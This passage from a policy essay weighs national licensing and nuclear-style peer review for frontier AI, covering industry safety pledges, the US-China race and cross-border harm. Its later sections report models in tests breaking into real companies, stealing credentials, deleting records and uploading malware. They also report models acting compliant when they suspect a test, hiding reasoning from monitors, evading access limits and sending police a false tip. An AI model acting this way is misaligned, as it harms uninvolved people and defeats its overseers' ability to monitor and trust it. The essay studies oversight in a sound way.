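Companies have faced the same choice as the two states, and Anthropic's experience is the best documented. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic voluntarily promised to stop training any model that reached a certain level of capability unless it could be confident that the model would be safe. It dropped the promise in February 2026. According to Semafor, one executive explained that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

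The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), attributes the change to "a collective action problem". If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because it expected a rival to be lax, as one would expect of a player in the game who has to choose without knowing the other's move.

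Besides rivalry, Anthropic (2026) blamed slow government action, an "anti-regulatory political climate" and tests that could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Some of the safeguards it had in mind for later models might be impossible for one company to build. Protecting weights against the most capable state hackers, for example, would probably require help from national security agencies.

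Anthropic replaced the old promise with commitments that depend on its competitors. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at the frontier can make such an argument, it will delay until it can too. These are sensible strategies for a trust dilemma. However, neither requires a delay when several companies are equally advanced and one of them is careless, which may be the most common and most dangerous situation. Anthropic also admits that it will often not know which situation it is in, but a regulator with access to every developer could tell it.

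The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described a likely vicious cycle in which weaker commitments speed up development and faster development prompts companies to weaken their commitments further. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned in September and accused the two companies of caring more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety.

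In November the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised a public statement against Anthropic. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while it "races to build it first", and of quietly weakening its safety pledges. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the statement appeared a day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. The signatories included safety researchers and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible and presumably would not object to losing the pause commitment.

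In an essay the same month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), defends the company's strategy by arguing that a careful company at the front can start a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies soon take an interest in the practice. There is some evidence for this, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's within months of the first one, and laws in California and New York now require such documents. Amodei acknowledges that leading the field also speeds it up, but he rejects a pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build the technology first.

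The episode is a small test of *r*. Anthropic's reputation suffered when it weakened its promise, and its chief executive responded with further voluntary measures but did not restore the promise. Its reputation also suffered more than those of less careful companies, because it had promised more. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. A company or government that has never claimed to be strict has less reputation to lose, so public shaming could discourage others from promising anything.

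National licensing would solve much of this problem within one country, but the race between the United States and China would remain. If every American developer had to meet the same conditions, none could gain by skipping them, and Anthropic would not have to guess what OpenAI was doing.

### What governments have done

Since 2025 the American government has mostly argued that it must not slow down. President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI oversight in January 2025 and six months later released a plan to accelerate innovation. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that when Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Trump called the warnings "a hoax" and said, "Whoever wins AI, wins." On that belief, the race is decided once, with no later rounds. Trump also said that the United States is ahead of China. He treated that lead as something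 to protect by going faster, though it could also be a reason to take more care, because the leader has time to spare.

Others in Trump's party want limited rules. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, told reporters that AI needed "some guardrails" but that the United States must not lose its edge over China, according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

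David Sacks, who shaped much of the administration's AI policy, told Amodei to slow down alone if he was worried and to stop pretending he needed permission. Sacks suspected an attempt to burden newer competitors with rules, and he pointed out that a company whose product enabled a serious cyberattack would face enormous liability. He is right that liability matters, since fear of being sued can make a company careful whatever its rivals do. But his advice to slow down alone is hard to reconcile with the president's argument that the United States cannot slow down because China would not, which gives Anthropic the same reason to keep pace with its own rivals.

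At the end of September, the Trump administration settled for a voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as making self-regulation Washington's official response to a run of safety failures. The accord mentions future "laws or regulations" only vaguely.

Europe has hesitated too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, by up to 16 months. It presented the change partly as help for European companies. The proposal left the main duties on frontier developers in place.

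Chinese officials debate such choices less openly, so outsiders know less about how rivalry affects their decisions. China's national standards committee has both issued warnings and expressed enthusiasm for innovation, as a government in either game might.

### Reasons to expect more restraint

However, neither China nor the United States would gain from an AI system that nobody controls, and both have begun to act on that. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results of President Xi's visit to Washington, including an AI dialogue, with its next exchange planned for November 2026, and a communication channel for AI incidents. Xi said during the visit that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). The agreement does not oblige either country to refuse a licence. It could still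 help in a trust dilemma, where each country would license strictly if it trusted the other to do the same, because governments that tell each other about accidents gradually learn how seriously the other takes them.

Some developers are asking for rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, with government support because some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would negotiate with authoritarian ones and try to verify compliance. Sam Altman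 of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call, and Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement.

A company caught in a prisoner's dilemma would ask for a rule that also binds its rivals, but so might a company that wanted to protect its lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but observes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and asks why the industry should police itself. The details of the requests matter more than the motives. In October someone leaked a draft safety bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. The company's head of federal affairs said the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted, partly because the ideas about pacing were so new. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why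 Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objects that a bill in circulation shows what its sponsor is asking for, and considers these terms too weak even as a compromise.

Voters may be a stronger influence than foreign reviewers. AI became an issue in the 2026 American midterm elections, and congressional leaders said that something should be done but had no firm plan. A government that expects to lose seats for being lax faces a larger *r* than a review meeting in Vienna could impose. However, some voters are angry about farmland, water and electricity bills near data centres, and a politician could satisfy them by moving a data centre without making its models any safer.

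The race may also be less inevitable than its participants suggest, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio calls it a choice. In the game, too, the payoffs depend partly on what governments believe, and a serious accident or better evidence about the risks could change those beliefs quickly. In December 2026, though, the American government was acting as if it would do best by being lax while the other country was strict. Nuclear-style peer review would not change its mind, because the embarrassment is too mild. Even if both countries had licensing laws, the strictness condition would probably not be met, except for dangers that both governments already fear.

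### Whether developers would move to lenient states

An AI developer can train its next model in another country, whereas a nuclear operator cannot move its reactor. A state that licenses strictly might therefore lose the industry and still be exposed to its products. Little direct evidence exists on whether developers would move, because no state has yet required a licence strict enough to make moving worthwhile, and American developers already operate in a fairly lenient country.

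Hardware is the main obstacle to a developer moving abroad. A frontier training run needs a huge number of advanced chips and enough electricity to run them, and most of the world's supply of both is in the United States and China. A developer leaving the United States would probably need American permission to export the best chips. It would also have to persuade its researchers to move, or lose the people who make it valuable.

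A licensing law of the kind Belfield proposes would also let the home government regulate the company's training runs abroad. An office in a friendlier country would not have been an easy way around the American export controls of June 2026 either.

Strict states also control access to their customers. Suppose a developer earns half its income in strict states, and those states shut out any company that trains without a licence. To keep the same income after moving, it would have to double what it earns elsewhere. If the strict states provided only a quarter of its income, it would have to earn a third more elsewhere, which looser rules might make possible. A coalition of large markets is therefore much harder to escape than a single country. Moving from Paris to Texas, for example, would do little to free Mistral from the EU's AI Act if it wanted to keep its European customers.

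Mistral's case is also a reason not to judge a country's safety by its rules. The company came last in the Future of Life Institute's index despite being based in the EU. Mistral replied, in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that the index penalises open-weight models, whose users can add their own controls. The grades also came out in July, a month before the Commission could enforce its rules on frontier models. Still, a developer that can do little about safety where it is has no need to move to another country.

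Control over customers does not constrain a developer that gives its weights away, a state programme that sells nothing, or a company that keeps its best model for its own research. Companies can also stay out of a market and keep developing their products elsewhere, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld its new image-capable Llama models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation.

The threat to leave may have more effect than any departure, because a government that believes it will loosen its rules before anyone goes. An established developer with data centres, staff and customers in one country is probably bluffing, but a new company that has not yet rented its first chips could simply start elsewhere. A strict state could therefore lose the next generation of developers without any of them moving out. This risk would be smaller if the licence applied only to the few very large training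 runs, which a new company could not afford anyway.

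## Whether the licensing state bears the harm

A state with no rival to fear may still license laxly if most of the people its developers could hurt live elsewhere. A regulator answers to its own government, so its rules will tend to reflect the harm to its own country. That country bears most of the harm from a reactor, but it could bear only a small part of the harm from frontier AI.

### What Chernobyl did to other countries

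On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and wind carried radioactive material over much of Europe. Sweden found out two days later, when a worker at the Forsmark plant set off a radiation alarm. The Soviet government admitted the accident that evening. In Britain, more than 2,000 kilometres away, rain washed radioactive caesium onto hill pastures, and the government restricted the sale of sheep from nearly 10,000 farms. The last restrictions ended in 2012.

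The Soviet Union still suffered far more than any other country. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months, and the authorities evacuated some 116,000 people that year. The Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, found significant caesium contamination across more than 200,000 square kilometres of Europe, over 70 per cent of it in those three countries. The Soviet government therefore had ample reason to run Chernobyl safely, even if it cared nothing about harm abroad.

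How much of the harm from a nuclear accident falls on the host state depends partly on where the borders are. Chernobyl is in Ukraine, about 16 kilometres from Belarus, and in 1986 both were part of the Soviet Union. With today's borders, much of the worst damage would be outside the host state. At Fukushima the wind blew most of the radioactive material over the Pacific, and Japan bore nearly all the harm.

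### Warning the neighbours and paying them

Five months after Chernobyl, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. If an accident may send a significant amount of radioactive material across a border, the state where it happened must notify the countries at risk "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and then any information that would help them limit the damage.

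The treaty sets no deadline in hours and no penalty, and the state that had the accident judges whether it is serious enough to report. States don't have to report accidents with nuclear weapons, although they may. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. French specialists traced it to somewhere between the Volga and the Urals, but Russia denied having had an accident. The cloud was too thin to endanger anyone in Europe, but the case showed that a state can stay silent even when its neighbours have measured the fallout.

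Separate treaties cover compensation for nuclear accidents. The oldest is the Paris Convention of 1960, and the others work in much the same way. The plant's operator alone is liable for the damage, even if it did nothing wrong, and it must have insurance or other funds ready. Victims therefore do not have to work out which supplier made a faulty part. They usually bring their claims in the country where the accident happened.

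Under the current Paris rules, an operator must be liable for at least €700 million, and states may demand more. A supplementary treaty adds public money to bring the total to €1.5 billion. That would cover only a few per cent of the over ¥10 trillion TEPCO has paid in compensation for Fukushima.

Membership in the liability treaties is also incomplete. The Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, reports in *Contracting Parties to the Paris Convention review implementation and nuclear liability issues* that the convention has 16 member countries, with 92 of the world's 415 operating reactors and only 6 of the 72 under construction. Thirteen of the 16 have joined the supplementary treaty. The United States, Japan and India belong to another treaty, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, which entered into force for Britain in January 2026. China and South Korea had joined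 none of the liability treaties by 2025.

A victim in a country outside the Paris Convention may get compensation if that country has no nuclear installations, or if its own law offers equivalent benefits in return. In April 2026 the members were still working to agree on what counts as equivalent, according to the NEA.

No treaty of either kind covers frontier AI. A developer's government has no general duty to warn other states, and a foreign victim would have to bring an ordinary lawsuit, which often means proving that the developer was at fault and that its model caused the loss.

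### A host that keeps the benefit and exports the harm

A state's share of the harm can change its licensing decision, as some illustrative figures show. Suppose an AI system would bring its host state a benefit of 10 and the world an expected harm of 50 (the size of the possible harm multiplied by its probability). A host that bears 80 per cent of the harm would lose 40 to gain 10, so it refuses the licence. A host that bears 10 per cent would lose 5 to gain 10, so it grants the licence and ends up 5 ahead, while everyone else loses 45. The decision changes at a share of 20 per cent, where the host's expected loss equals its benefit.

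Most licensing decisions are about which conditions to set rather than whether to grant a licence, but the same reasoning applies. Suppose an extra safeguard costs 3 and halves the expected harm from 50 to 25. The world as a whole would gain 22. But a host that bears 10 per cent of the harm would spend 3 to save 2.5, so it leaves the safeguard out. Peer reviewers could still find nothing wrong with its regulator.

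The mismatch can also make a host too strict. If the same system brought other countries a benefit of 60, perhaps through new medicines, the world would gain a net 20. A host that bore 80 per cent of the harm would still refuse a licence. Reviewers who want licences to reflect the whole world's interests should therefore ask about foreign benefits as well as foreign harm.

Even partial liability would change the host's calculation. The host that bears 10 per cent of the harm will refuse the licence once it expects to pay more than 5 of the 45 that foreigners would lose, or about a ninth, provided it treats its developer's payments as its own loss. A fund that covers only a few per cent of a very large disaster would not be enough. Even with compulsory insurance, a company cannot pay out more than it owns, so the worst outcomes would have the least effect on its decisions.

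### Why the weakest regulator matters

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five states license frontier AI and each regulator has a 10 per cent chance each year of making a grave licensing error. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. If every regulator halves its own chance of error, that figure falls to 23 per cent, but the chance of at least one grave error within ten years is still 92 per cent.

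Regulators are unlikely to be equally good. Suppose that four of five regulators each have a 2 per cent chance of a grave error and the fifth has a 40 per cent chance. The chance of at least one error is then 45 per cent. Making the four good regulators perfect would reduce it only to 40 per cent, while bringing the fifth up to their standard would reduce it to 10 per cent. If peer review mostly attracts conscientious regulators, who invite reviewers because they want to improve, it will mostly miss the regulators whose improvement would reduce the risk most.

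The calculation matters less for reactors, because a bad regulator in one country mainly endangers that country and its neighbours. A badly licensed AI model could do harm anywhere with an internet connection, so each of the five states has to worry about all five regulators.

The assumption that the regulators err independently is doubtful. If all five relied on the same faulty test, they would make the same error in the same year. The chance of any grave error would then be below 41 per cent, but five dangerous models might get licences at once. Something like this happened in 2026, when several developers relied on one testing company.

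### Break-ins during tests

That company was Irregular, which builds hacking exercises for AI developers. In a "capture the flag" exercise, a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden information. The exercises should have had no internet connection, but some did, and models from at least three developers used the connection to enter the systems of real organisations.

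Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account. In one exercise, the fictional company shared its name with a real one. The model Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took passwords and other credentials, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised that the company was real and carried on. Anthropic later added that the model had deleted records.

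Another model, Claude Mythos 5, wrote a malicious package and uploaded it to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. In about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans PyPI packages for malware, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. A third model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped once it identified the target as real. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

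The models had been told that they were offline, and Anthropic at first described the break-ins as closer to operational failures than to model failures. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. A licensing rule about network connections would fix the operational failure but not the models' recklessness.

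Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. It said that Irregular had accidentally given the model internet access (CBS News, *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*) and that the model exploited a security flaw in a "third-party service" (Reuters, *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing*, 2026).

Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the model guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two. It stopped after identifying the companies as real. *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Google said the companies had suffered no damage and that it did not regard the behaviour as misaligned. This was a milder verdict than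 Anthropic reached on its own models.

Anthropic informed Irregular, PyPI's staff and the affected organisations, and Google says it made sure its three victims knew. Anthropic's reports don't name the victims or their countries, and don't mention informing any foreign government. Meta's and Google's public statements are no more specific about location. At least one victim of an AI agent in 2026 was outside the United States, since Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026) concerns a German website.

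The damage was small, and a few hundred rows of data hardly justify notifying foreign governments. But a more capable model could do much more damage in the same way, and a duty to notify modelled on the nuclear one would not fit well. After a reactor accident, officials can tell from the wind which neighbours to warn, whereas nobody could have known which countries the 15 systems would be in when Mythos 5 uploaded its package. A workable duty would probably require the developer to tell its own regulator at once, and that regulator to tell all the others.

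A licence for public release would not have prevented any of these cases, because they happened during tests. A test might also take place in another country. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test run by Britain's AI Security Institute, this time with deliberate internet access. An American company had built the model and a British public body was operating it, so each government could reasonably have expected the other to warn any victims.

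### The weaknesses in cryptography

The findings of December 2026 could affect every state. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each company had found flaws in some of the encryption methods that secure the internet. The flaws are mathematical, so they exist wherever people use those methods. They do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public.

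The American government was the first to know that AI labs might be able to break encryption. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) relays a report by Axios that private talks began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials from the Department of Commerce's testing centre and the National Security Agency (NSA) that their models were making much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. The NSA protects secret American networks and intercepts foreign communications. The administration asked the companies to pause the work, though it is unclear whether all of them did.

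*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December three American agencies publicly warned of "recent discoveries" affecting cryptography in current use, and that the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to replace it faster. A day later Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels.

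Claessens (2026) reports in *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie* that the European Commission said it shared the American concerns and that German officials did not rule out bringing forward their own deadlines. It is not publicly known whether either had advance notice. Most of the world's governments presumably learned of the problem from the news.

There are good reasons for telling some governments before others. Unlike a warning about a reactor, which helps no one cause a second accident, a precise warning about cryptography shows attackers where to look. The NSA took a sensible approach by publishing the remedy, which is to switch to the newer standards, while the companies kept their methods secret. According to Constantin, the NSA also gave its warning sooner than the companies had expected.

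But the order in which governments heard depended on American alliances rather than on who was most exposed. The host state also had mixed motives, because a weakness in widely used encryption endangers American banks but could also help the NSA read other countries' messages. In the calculation above, the host merely ignored the harm to foreigners. Here it could benefit from some of that harm, so a regulator that reported to the intelligence services would have a reason to keep quiet. Nothing public suggests that the NSA delayed its warning for that purpose, but other states have no way to check.

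### Accidents, copied weights and slow harm

Licensing works best against sudden accidents such as the break-ins. The regulator knows who is running the model and where, and it can require isolated test networks, live monitoring and a way to stop the model. A state that licensed testing as strictly as it licenses reactor construction would probably have prevented most of the 2026 cases, wherever the victims were.

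Misuse through copied weights is a harder case, because a licence can require the developer to guard the weights and forbid it to publish them, but does not bind a thief. Constantin reports that American intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. Criminals are a wider danger. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks by hackers using AI. Hospitals and water plants were among the likely targets. A hospital in a poor country, with old computers and nobody to update them, would be easier to attack than one in Boston, so the host's share of this harm may be especially low.

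Licensing is least suited to slow social harm, such as lost jobs or growing dependence on AI companions. A regulator deciding on a training run can't predict what millions of users will do over the next ten years, and no single model will have caused the result. The country where the users live is often better placed to act, because it can regulate companion apps or protect its workers without anyone's permission. But domestic regulation does not always work. If a bank in Ohio replaces its call centre in Manila with an American model, the harm falls on the Philippines, but both the model and its user are under American law.

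### Whether self-interest is enough

Defenders of national licensing can reply that a serious AI accident would also badly hurt the main hosts, the United States and China. Both have large economies that depend on computers, and no government wants its own power grid to fail. If they are right, a regulator that considered only its own citizens might still be strict enough to protect everyone else.

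How far this holds depends on the kind of harm. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's economic output but has only about 4 per cent of its people. If harm follows economic output, as it might in an attack on banks, the American share of the expected harm of 50 is about 12.5. That exceeds the benefit of 10, so the United States refuses the licence. If harm follows population, as it might in a pandemic, the American share is about 2, and it grants the licence. China has roughly a sixth of both output and population, so its share of the harm is about 8 in either case, and it would grant the licence.

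Self-interest is a stronger protection against a disaster that would kill everyone, because the licensing state would lose everything too. But the level of risk it finds acceptable would still differ from the world's. If every life counts equally and only the United States benefits, the world has about 24 times as much to lose as the United States and would want the risk to be about 24 times smaller.

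The American record in 2026 supports this reply more than the president's speeches suggest. According to Constantin, the NSA reviews unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several. It acted without a licensing law or pressure from foreign reviewers, because officials saw a danger to their own country. But they were protecting American national security, and they would have much less reason to act on a model that was dangerous mainly to people in Lagos or Jakarta.

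Japan's experience is a further reason for doubt. Japan bore nearly all the harm from Fukushima, so it had about as strong an incentive to regulate strictly as a country can have, yet its regulator still gave way to the plant's operator. A smaller country that hosted a frontier developer would have a weaker incentive. The United Arab Emirates, for example, has about 0.1% of the world's people. If it licensed a frontier developer, it could gain a new industry while nearly everyone at risk lived elsewhere.

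## What outside reviewers could see of a developer and its regulator

If self-interest does not keep a regulator strict, outsiders have to notice when it is lax. Reviewers of a nuclear regulator know what its inspectors should be looking at and how to measure it, while reviewers of an AI regulator would often know neither.

### Observing a reactor and observing a model

A reactor stays on one site for decades, and its instruments continuously measure temperature, pressure and radiation. Many of its safety limits come from physics. The fuel sits in zirconium alloy tubes, which react with steam faster as they get hotter, so American rules require operators to show that the tubes would stay below 1,204°C even if a pipe broke and the reactor lost its cooling water. Engineers from rival countries can check that calculation and get the same answer.

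Operators also have to report what goes wrong. In the United States, they must tell the NRC about an emergency within an hour of declaring it, and about many lesser events within four or eight hours. The world's power reactors have run for a total of roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so a regulator puzzled by a pump failure can usually find a similar one elsewhere.

| | Power reactor | Frontier model |
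|---|---|---|
| Location | One site for decades | Copies in any suitable data centre |
| Limits | Temperatures, pressures and doses with a physical basis | Test scores, with no agreed point at which a model becomes dangerous |
| Size | Power output, which outsiders can measure | Training computation, mostly known from the developer's records |
| Events | Operators log them and must report them | Transcripts may record them, but someone has to find them |
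| Track record | About 20,000 reactor-years worldwide | Often only months for each model |
| Experiments | Nobody can melt down a power reactor to study it | Testers can run a copy thousands of times |

Models are easier to inspect than reactors in some ways, because a developer can keep a transcript of everything a model writes and does, and search it later. The slow damage to the reactor at Davis-Besse left no such record. But transcripts help a regulator only if the developer keeps them, searches them and hands over what it finds.

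### Twelve days at an AI regulator

A hypothetical country with two frontier developers has had a licensing law for three years. It invites 16 foreign officials to spend 12 days with its regulator, as in an IRRS mission.

On the first two days the team reads the law, the regulator's self-assessment, its budget and its staff list. These show whether the regulator can refuse a licence, who can overrule it and whether it has enough people to read the applications. Little of this is secret, so the nuclear method would work well. These documents would not reveal informal pressure, such as a phone call from a minister. The team could look for signs of it, such as a draft refusal that became an approval within a week.

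Suppose the regulator's register shows 20 applications and no refusals. The developers may have prepared well, or the regulator may never refuse anyone. To find out, outside reviewers would need to see withdrawn applications and any conditions that officials added during the process. Trade secrecy could limit this access, because the size and date of a planned training run would help a rival guess a company's next product. Anthropic partly addresses this problem in one of its risk reports by withholding some text from the public but showing it to some outside reviewers and asking them whether the redactions are appropriate. A foreign team could work in the same way, provided that the company did not choose who saw the full text.

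Reviewers spend days four and five on a single licence file, which contains the developer's argument that its model is safe, the test results and the regulator's questions. The questions are the best evidence of the regulator's quality, because a specific question, such as why a test ran only 50 times, shows that the official who asked it had read the file.

The host would withhold more from this file than from any other for national security reasons. Detailed results on hacking or biological weapons matter most to the decision, but they could help an attacker, so the host would probably classify them. The team might learn only that a test took place and who signed for it. Even with full access, the team could not say that the regulator was wrong to approve a model that refused 97 per cent of harmful requests, because no international standard sets the figure. An IRRS team can compare what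 it finds with the IAEA's safety standards, but *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) points out that there are no formal standards for verifying AI development.

On day six the team compares the regulator's register of incidents with press reports and the companies' own publications. The comparison shows how quickly companies report incidents and whether officials follow up, but the register can contain only incidents that somebody has discovered. If the host has classified some incidents, the team may not even learn how many.

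The team spends days seven and eight at a developer's offices, watching the regulator's inspectors. It is a bad sign if the inspectors look only at the company's prepared slides instead of searching the monitoring records themselves. Anthropic has reported that its automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, which are the tasks a model practises on, but that staff sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so the faulty tasks stayed in use longer. Inspectors will therefore learn more from the dismissed warnings than from the policy on warnings. The developer would probably keep foreign visitors away from its code and training methods, so the team might hear the inspectors' questions but not the answers.

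On day nine the review team visits a data centre, where it can see the guards, the chips and the electricity meters, but not what the chips are calculating.

On day ten, the team privately interviews junior inspectors and the developer's safety staff, who may describe things that aren't in any file, such as a manager overruling an inspector. But confidentiality agreements and security clearances would keep some of them quiet, and the team has time for only a few dozen conversations. The team spends the last two days writing its draft and checking it with the host.

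An international peer review team would learn a good deal about the regulator's powers, staff and practices, but much less about whether the regulator had made the right decisions, because judging those requires evidence about the models themselves.

### What a test can establish

A test can prove that a model is able to do something harmful, but a clean result does not prove the opposite. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that Britain's AI Security Institute ran 43 times on Claude Mythos 5, online and with the model's usual cyber safeguards off. The model took unauthorised actions in nine of those runs. At that rate, a tester who stopped after five runs would have had about a 31 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong.

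Rarer failures are much harder to catch. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful once in every 10,000 uses. A thousand test runs would have a 90 per cent chance of missing it, but a million uses would produce about a hundred cases.

The choice of test is a separate difficulty. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) observe in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that even if outsiders could prove that a model scores below a set level on a risk test, someone would still have to show that this level deals with the danger. Developers might also train for the test. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI company, warned in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that companies could try to "game" the benchmarks on which regulation depends. A regulator can keep its tests secret to prevent this, but foreign reviewers would then have to take the quality of the tests on trust,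 unless the regulator showed them the tests and risked a leak.

Unlike reactors, some models also behave differently when they detect signs of a test. Upstox, an Indian brokerage that also publishes news, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned about whether it was being evaluated and generally became more compliant when it suspected so. Anthropic called the effect moderate and argued that it could still learn about important problems through better tests, tools for examining a model's internal workings, and observation of pilot use.

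That was a reasonable position on an older model. However, according to sources in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. If so, a regulator should give less weight to good behaviour in a test and more to records of ordinary use, though bad behaviour in a test is still informative.

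Training records can also help. In an experiment, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments in which it could score well by cheating. In cybersecurity simulations, this model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The company's ordinary models did nothing as bad in the same simulations. Anthropic had also frozen changes to its training environments for about a month in spring 2026, and found problems in more than 10 per cent of those it was using. A regulator could ask every developer for that percentage, and for proof that it had fixed the faulty environments before the next training run. The regulator would then know how carefully each company had trained its model, though not whether the model is safe.

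### Models that never leave the company

A regulator cannot test a model it does not know about. Mills reported for Axios on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. The report drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the companies. Some insiders think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. People at both companies are also discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

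Her sources are anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing than others to talk to a journalist. But the companies did not deny having such models. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow more security work.

Internal use of unreleased models is already substantial. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic's staff were using an unreleased model heavily for coding, producing data and work done by AI agents. The company had no plans to release the model and described it as one of many exploratory versions it trains in the normal course of research.

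Outsiders sometimes learn what an unreleased model can do from its achievements, as when an Anthropic mathematician used a research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. They may also learn it from an accident. Mills attributes a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to unreleased models.

If the law in the imagined country covered only public release, its register would not list any of these models, and the reviewers could still find every file in order and write a favourable report. Under such a law, keeping the most powerful models inside the company, as some insiders propose, would put them outside the regulator's authority. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It would protect the public from misuse by customers, but not from a model that its own developer cannot control.

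The law would therefore have to make developers declare every model above a certain size, including those they use only themselves. Inspectors would have records to examine, since Anthropic said in August that it had extended its monitoring to most of its internal use of frontier agents. These checks happen after a model acts, so they would help inspectors reconstruct what it had done but not stop it.

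### A false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model to think up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) summarises the instructions, which prohibited logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not mention forms. The model wrote that it had seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the website gave no description.

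Anthropic found the false tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after Claude submitted it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when the company told them on 7 October, nine days later. The police found the tip marked as spam in their records and called the delay "unacceptable".

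The tip did little harm because nobody investigated it. But if the foreign team had visited an American regulator in August, it would have found no entry for this case in the incident register, even though nobody was hiding anything. Asking the victim would not have helped either, because the police did not know what they had received.

The case was one of several in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026). Claude models had also used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on their web tool. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the break-ins it had disclosed earlier. It then cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could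 confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

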